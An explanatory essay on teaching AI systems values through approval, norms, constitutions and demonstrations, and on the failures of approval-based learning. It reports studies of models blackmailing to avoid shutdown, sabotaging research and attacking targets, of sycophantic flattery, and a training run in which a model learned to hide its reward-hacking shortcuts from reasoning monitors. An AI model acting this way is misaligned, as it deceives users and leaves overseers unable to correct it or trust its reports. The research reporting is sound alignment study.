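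Janhonen's hard limits, such as the ban on killing, apply from the start because early mistakes could be dangerous. A small child who hits people does little damage while learning not to, but a robot might be strong enough to flip a car on its first day. Janhonen accepts that one could reasonably argue for removing these limits once socialisation had succeeded. Keeping them would be safer, because good behaviour so far may show only that the machine has learned when people react.

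The imagined audience is the hardest part to build. A robot meets only a small sample of society, and Janhonen warns that a few very active users would dominate any estimate based on the web. Language models did well in the tests by Strimling and colleagues, so one could now supply much of the audience's opinion.

### Acceptable behaviour and networks of norms

Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed a similar plan for robots in 2018. They think research on machine ethics has focused too much on dilemmas that even people cannot agree about. They think machines should instead learn which behaviour is socially acceptable from social rewards, with something like needs connecting those rewards to goals. The University of Oxford's *From social interaction to ethical AI*, a summary of a talk on the same plan, says that engineers cannot vet a machine before release as they would an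 ordinary product if it will go on learning from people afterwards. Such a machine must be able to work out what people accept and respond to their feedback.

Acceptability is a more realistic target than perfect ethics and easier to measure. But in an office where everyone passes on secrets, doing so is acceptable. A machine that aimed only at local acceptability would have no reason to question this custom, whereas Janhonen's final stage allows a machine to question it.

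In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz start from what people expect of one another. They divide moral competence into five parts: a system of norms, a vocabulary for discussing them, the ability to judge what others do, the ability to make moral decisions, and the ability to communicate about them, for example by criticising or apologising. The norms form a network in which a specific rule, such as not eating with one's fingers, may serve a broader principle, such as politeness to the elderly, and ultimately a value such as respect. The context determines which norms apply and which matter most.

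Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count an instruction as a norm only if enough people follow it and demand that others follow it too. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so this is only a common preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm. They write a norm as:

N = 𝔻(A, C)

Here A is an action, C is a context, and 𝔻 is a number from 0 to 1. The action is prohibited at 0, optional at 0.5 and required at 1. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene.

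According to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, such an agent could learn norms from instruction, from what people do, from the consequences of actions, and from approval and disapproval, but each source has gaps. People who obey a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer could notice. Nobody gets praised for standing in a queue, and disapproval appears only when someone breaks a norm. Disapproval is therefore rarest in well-behaved societies, where designers would most like a machine to learn. Learning by trial and error among real people is risky, and building a realistic virtual society may be as hard as writing the norms.

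This is a serious problem for Janhonen's design, which depends heavily on disapproval. Malle and his colleagues conclude that designers should give a machine a starting set of norms and let it revise them by learning and asking for advice. They also want the machine to represent norms explicitly, so that it can recognise when two conflict and explain its choice. Janhonen would sometimes accept "everybody else was doing it" as an explanation.

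### Constitutions and model specifications

Language models already know many norms from pretraining, so their developers' task is to get them to act on the right ones. Human-feedback training has long been the main method, and it worked fairly well for conversation. Developers now also write long documents that describe how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

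In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) distinguish two approaches behind such documents. One teaches a model to follow clear rules. The other explains values and reasons, in the hope that the model will develop good judgement and work out what to do where no rule applies. They associate the first more with OpenAI's document and the second more with Anthropic's.

Both approaches still require interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between principles in model specifications. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguous passages. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also had clearly different priorities.

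A document of this kind has little effect unless developers train the model on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models on documents about the constitution and on good answers to difficult questions, then uses reinforcement learning in many kinds of situations. Anthropic adopted these methods after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had mostly used human feedback on conversations, and it did not carry over well to work with software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught them about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people.

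### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether showing a model good behaviour is enough. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then they trained copies of it on different examples.

| Training examples | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
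| About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas themselves | About 1% |

The assistant behaved well in every example, so the large difference between 15% and 3% cannot come from the choices it made. When the researchers instead selected examples using the model that scored answers for human-feedback training, the result was worse than 15%. That model apparently measured good behaviour poorly in these situations.

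The advice examples are especially informative because they least resembled the tests. In them, a person was tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and the assistant helped them think it through. These examples worked as well as the larger set of examples with reasons, with only about a twenty-eighth as much text. Their quality also mattered, since Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

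The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the explanations, the researchers instructed a model to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, so a model trained on the resulting examples may have learned caution or deference as well as reasons. Anthropic has used these methods in all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 presumably had similar training before it attacked real targets in AISI's test. Explaining reasons evidently helps, but it does not guarantee good behaviour.

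### How the same examples can teach different values

A further experiment suggests why reasons help. Chloe Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by attachment to America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

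Wittgenstein's pupil had the same problem, because the examples fitted more than one rule. The documents gave each copy a reason to continue one way rather than another, even though the models only read them and did not participate.

The researchers then used the method on a more serious problem, models that harm people to protect themselves or their goals. They wrote a specification explaining why a model should not do this, trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, and then trained them on simple conversations that followed it. Misconduct in tests like Anthropic's fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the documents, conversations that included step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With far more conversations of this kind, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly make learning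 more efficient.

They also compared a specification of five rules with one that added reasons and one that added many detailed subrules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm, which is what Arvan feared from machines that interpret moral terms freely. In one model, this happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Reasons probably help because knowing a rule's purpose makes it easier to recognise that an interpretation defeating that purpose is wrong.

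OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a related method. Researchers trained one version of a model on about 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, a second on as many about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then had training in reasoning but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first version did best and the second did worst. In more realistic conversations and tasks, these differences mostly disappeared, and the second version sometimes did better than the first.

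The results may be compatible. The Qwen models improved far more with both documents and demonstrations than with either alone, and OpenAI gave its models no demonstrations of good conduct after the documents. Its documents also described fictional choices rather than the principles the model was supposed to follow.

### Learning from a simulated society

Ruibo Liu and colleagues came closer to socialising a language model in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (2023). They built a simulated society of language models, in which one drafted an answer to a sensitive question, others criticised and rated it, and the first revised it. The researchers then trained a separate model on records of these exchanges, including the weak drafts and the criticism. That model did better than models trained by several standard methods, including human-feedback training,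 on six sets of alignment tests and in people's ratings.

This is evidence that criticism and revision are useful to learn from. But the trained model learned from records of other models' participation, much like someone who learns to argue by reading transcripts of debates. The critics had also learned what to object to from earlier training on human text and feedback. The society therefore gave the trained model a better way to learn existing values, but it included no people to correct the critics' mistakes.

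### What each method leaves to be learned

| Method | What designers specify | What the system has to learn | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Rules and the meanings of their terms | How to recognise cases that fall under them | None |
| Janhonen's design | Sensitivity to disapproval, and hard limits | What people accept, where, and eventually why | High, because people react to what the machine does |
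| The plan of Rolf, Crook and Steil | Social rewards and needs | Which behaviour is acceptable | High |
| Malle and colleagues' norm network | Starting norms and a format for new ones | Contexts, strengths and local norms | Moderate to high, including asking for advice |
| Human-feedback training | Instructions for raters, and which answers they see | What the raters prefer | Low, because the model cannot discuss the ratings |
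| Demonstrations | Examples of good conduct | The principle behind the examples | None |
| Constitutions and specifications with reasons | Principles and their purposes | How to apply them in new cases | None during training on documents |
| Training on a simulated society | The questions, the critics and the rating system | How to improve an answer after criticism | Indirect, through records of exchanges between models |

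### A request to break a confidence

Suppose an AI assistant keeps the calendar for Leila's team. Leila tells it that she has hospital treatment on Thursdays and asks it to tell nobody. A week later, her manager asks the assistant why she is always away on Thursdays.

A designer could give the assistant a rule never to reveal what someone tells it in confidence. The rule gives the right answer here, but the wrong one if Leila collapses at her desk and a paramedic asks about her treatment. The designer might add an exception for disclosures that benefit the person. The manager could then argue that knowing about the treatment would let him reduce her workload, and an assistant that was free to interpret "benefit" might agree.

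A norm network handles this better because its norms depend on context. Revealing the treatment might have a value of 0.05, close to a prohibition, when a manager is curious, and 0.95 when a paramedic needs to know. The assistant may also have a norm of answering its manager's questions, with a value of 0.8. That norm is closer to optional than the prohibition is, so the assistant should keep the secret. But somebody has to supply these numbers, and the assistant has to recognise when it has been told something in confidence, even if nobody says so.

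A model trained on text needs less help. The text describes doctors, priests, friends and gossips, so the model can probably distinguish a medical emergency from a manager's curiosity. The text also describes many people who gave secrets away, so the model needs further training to keep them. Demonstrations could teach it to refuse direct questions, but it might then say, "I can't discuss her medical treatment," which reveals the secret. If the training also explained that people confide in others because they want to control who knows, the model could infer that a hint would do the same harm.

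Learning from correction works badly at first. If the assistant tells the manager, he may thank it, and Leila may never find out. If it keeps the secret, nobody praises it, because nobody else knows there was anything to keep. Janhonen's imagined audience would help, provided the assistant predicted what Leila and others would think if they knew. If Leila does find out and objects, the assistant gets a clear signal, but it cannot make the manager forget. It also has to work out whether the lesson applies to her health, this manager or anything people say in private. An explanation from Leila would settle this question much faster than further mistakes would.

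Participation is more useful before anything goes wrong. When Leila first mentions the treatment, the assistant can ask what it should say if somebody asks about Thursdays. She might want it to say only that she is unavailable, or she might reply that her manager knows but her colleagues do not. The assistant could not have learned this from a specification or general reading, however well it understood confidentiality.

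## What goes wrong when a system learns values from approval and disapproval?

If Leila's assistant tells her manager about her hospital treatment and the manager thanks it, the manager has rewarded it for betraying her. This can happen because approval is only a sign that someone has acted well. A learner can use approval to find out whether it acted well, as someone who wants a warm room reads a thermometer to decide whether to light the fire. But it can also seek approval for its own sake, like someone who holds a match under the thermometer to get a high reading.

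A system that aims at approval itself has a reason to flatter people and to hide whatever they would dislike. Treating approval only as evidence of what is right removes that reason, but the system can still learn the wrong values from bad teachers or from a whole society that is mistaken.

### Rewarding approval rewards flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

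The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

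Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. Such training pushes a model towards answers with a high reward while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour. In an idealised version, their result implies:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(βr) for agreeing answers ÷ average of e^(βr) for correcting answers)

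Here r is an answer's reward, and β measures how strongly the training favors higher rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and answers that agree always score one point more than answers that correct the user. After training, the model will agree about 40% of the time if β is 1, and about 83% if β is 3. If answers that correct the user scored higher, the same training would make the model agree less, so the bias comes from the rewards and training amplifies it.

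To see how common this bias is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which predict how people would rate a reply. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average score. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, which would make thumbs-up buttons an especially poor source of ratings.

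Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer suggested alongside the question already influenced models with only pretraining, and a professor's suggestion influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. But these models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Versions with later training abandoned correct answers more often. When the user named another answer, these versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. Several switched almost as readily when they had been confident in their original answer.

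In one family of models, the tendency to give in was strongest after training on example answers and weakened after training on preferences. In another, it grew at every stage of training. Models may therefore learn to give in partly by imitating agreeable assistants, before anyone rates their answers.

### Flattering people about their own conduct

Flattery does more harm when people ask whether they have behaved badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

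An earlier version of the study (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had decided that the poster was. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The community may have been too harsh or mistaken in some of them, but it is unlikely to have been wrong in about half.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality. If developers train on such ratings, the model will learn to flatter, and its flattery will make its raters worse at judging their own behaviour.

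One remedy is to reduce the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. But this requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as mentioning only the facts that suit the user.

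*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because raters' choices always mix up good answers with agreeable ones. It recommends telling models what not to do instead. The argument seems too pessimistic about preference data, since the reward models favoured correction on most of Shapira's questions. Disapproval can also be biased, because people who dislike being corrected can click thumbs-down.

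For personal advice, a better remedy may be a model designed to win the approval of bystanders, as Janhonen proposes with the imagined audience. Bystanders like the members of the Reddit forum gain little by pleasing the person who posted, so a model that needed their approval would be less likely to flatter the user. It would also have to take into account the other person in the conflict, whom the flattering model in Cheng's experiments mentioned less often.

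### Hiding instead of changing

People can disapprove only of what they notice. If they notice a bad act with probability q and impose a penalty L, the learner loses q × L on average. The learner can reduce this loss by giving up the act or by making it harder to notice.

The second effect occurred in a training run at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and in this run a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the reasoning too. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as passing a programming test without solving the problem.

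Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a training run that penalized the model's reasoning. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

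If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. The penalty therefore affected whether the model mentioned its shortcuts much more than how often it took them.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. The model didn't need to plan any deception. Writing about shortcuts lowered its reward, so it learned to do so less often, but shortcuts it didn't mention weren't penalised. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar result after penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat.

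Children respond to punishment this way too. In 2011 the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared pupils at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. Experimenters told children not to peek at a toy, then left them alone with it. Most children at both schools peeked, but those from the harsh school were more likely to lie about it, and they lied more convincingly.

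A person who complies with a norm behaves as others want, at least while they are watching, whereas a person who has internalised it treats the norm as a reason in itself. Janhonen lists three motives for compliance: fear of punishment, desire for esteem and the wish to meet other people's expectations. Only the last can keep someone honest when nobody is watching. Janhonen also notes that a machine that has to minimise disapproval could comply without internalising anything, by avoiding people altogether.

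A promising reply is to separate confession from punishment, as parents do when they promise not to be angry if a child tells the truth. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in 2025. After answering, a model wrote a separate confession, which they rewarded only for honesty, and admitting to misconduct did not reduce the reward for the original answer. This helps developers keep learning about misconduct, but it doesn't make the model dislike cheating. The method also works only where developers can check some of the confessions.

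### Tay and the mistaken majority

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Olson (2022) recounts in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that Tay called feminism a cancer but also said it loved feminism.

Tay is weaker evidence about moral learning than its fame suggests. Some of its worst messages were sentences that users had made it repeat word for word, which does not show that it had acquired bad values. Microsoft also blamed a coordinated attack. But Olson's general point does not depend on how Tay worked. If a machine gets all its moral beliefs from the people around it, any true ones are a matter of luck, since other people could have taught it the opposite just as easily.

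Newer models can also adopt a group's wrong answer. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and people went along with the actors about a third of the time. In 2024 Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues adapted such experiments to language models. Every model tested moved somewhat towards the majority, whether or not the majority was right, and more so when it was less certain of its own answer. Models trained to follow instructions were less susceptible than those with only pretraining. This contrasts with what Yao and colleagues found about objections from a single user, so resisting a group may require a different skill from resisting one user.

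Following a majority is often sensible. If nine people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Tay's attackers were working together, so hundreds of their messages should have counted for little more than one. A learner can protect itself by checking whether its sources are independent and whether they have been reliable before. Children do some of this by about age four, when they prefer to learn new words from people who have named familiar objects correctly.

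Olson would go further and give machines a few moral principles, such as one against harming people, that no amount of data could override. A machine could then treat a troll's message as evidence of what some people believe without adopting that belief. To test this, Olson adapts the moral/conventional task. Researchers would train a machine on ordinary moral and conventional judgements, then on the same cases with the verdicts reversed. The machine should accept the new verdict on wearing a suit to a meeting but still judge that hitting people with a bat is wrong.

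Current models would probably do badly on this test. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give malicious answers on unrelated subjects just by training it on insecure code. Olson also admits that the people who write fixed principles may share the mistakes of their society.

### Could a socialised machine become a reformer?

A machine can learn something unjust without anyone attacking it. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental program to rate job applicants, using ten years of past applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon corrected it for particular words but could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and eventually abandoned the project.

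Amazon's staff could recognise this as a mistake because they already believed that such discrimination was wrong. When nearly everyone shares an error, nobody can correct the machine. Janhonen hopes that it could correct itself at a later stage of reasoning, modelled on the last of Kohlberg's stages. Janhonen also accepts the psychologist Paul Bloom's view that people need reasoning, not just approval, to improve their moral ideas.

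But learning from approval does not by itself produce such a stage. Suppose a machine in 1780 learns from the reactions of slave owners. If it concludes that slavery is wrong and outputs that conclusion, they will disapprove, and the conclusion will count as an error in training. Better reasoning would not help, because the machine would use it to predict more accurately what slave owners want to hear.

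Human reformers have usually relied on something other than their neighbours' approval. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked Americans how they could celebrate the Declaration of Independence while keeping slaves. He appealed to a principle they already accepted and showed that their conduct violated it. Enslaved people also knew what slavery did to them, whether or not others approved of it.

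A machine could look for conflicts between the principles a society accepts and how its members behave, and it could give weight to the people whom a practice harms. In either case, its designers would have to make it value something besides approval, such as consistency or the welfare of victims. Including the victims' reactions in an average would not be enough, because the victims may be few, and frightened people often don't protest.

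Defenders of approval-learning can reply that societies approve of reasoning too. People praise those who admit a mistake or point out an unwelcome truth, and a machine might learn to do both. But people tend to praise reformers long after their work is done. A machine that learned from this praise would rate Frederick Douglass highly but might not recognise a reformer whom most people still regard as a nuisance.

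Text may help more than approval does because it preserves arguments from many societies, including those made by the societies' critics. Researchers could study this by training a model only on text from before a successful reform and testing whether it could work out the reformers' conclusions from principles their society already accepted. They would also have to leave out any earlier text in which critics made the same arguments.

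Even a machine that could do this might be wrong, as many would-be reformers are, so it would be safer for it to argue for a change than to act on it alone. To argue, it must be able to hear people's objections and reply to them, which is participation in the full sense. Signals of approval and disapproval don't give it that opportunity.

### Local and global approval

Designers also have to decide whose reactions to count. A machine is easy to misuse if it learns only from the people it is dealing with, and it may suit nobody if it learns from everyone. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4o because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that "a single default can't capture every preference".

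Janhonen leans towards local approval, because a machine that followed a global average would seem like a patronising outsider imposing its values. Janhonen also doubts that the most widely shared norms are the best ones. For example, a machine should not serve attractive people first, even though people may agree more about who is physically attractive than about justice.

Distinguishing morality from convention partly solves the problem. Local people are the right authorities on whether to take off one's shoes, because the custom exists only through their expectations, but they have no such authority over whether to beat a servant. The servant's complaint should count even if the whole household approves of the beating, and outsiders may judge the household more fairly than its members do. But people disagree about which norms are conventions. Some think a rule about modest dress is a local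 custom, while others think breaking it is a serious wrong, so a designer who classifies the rule either way takes a side in that disagreement.

People also differ in how strongly they express themselves. Janhonen worries that a machine would learn most from those who react dramatically and too little from quiet people. The machine could correct for this by learning how each person usually reacts, so that a slight frown from a reserved person would count as much as shouting from an excitable one.

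### Learning from mistakes when mistakes are costly

Learning from disapproval requires mistakes, since people cannot object to something that has not happened. Janhonen would use hard limits to rule out the most dangerous ones, such as killing someone. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake with millions of people before anybody corrects it. If an update to ChatGPT had led one in 10,000 of its 500 million weekly users to do something rash, 50,000 people would have done so.

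Disapproval may also come too late or not at all. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to conclude that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended, partly because many people who received bad advice were pleased with it. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before release and sometimes try new models with volunteers first. Training a model in a simulated society would be even safer, but Janhonen warns that a simulation built from online behaviour would have the same biases. A machine trained there would still need a cautious trial among real people, where it could make only mistakes that they could undo.
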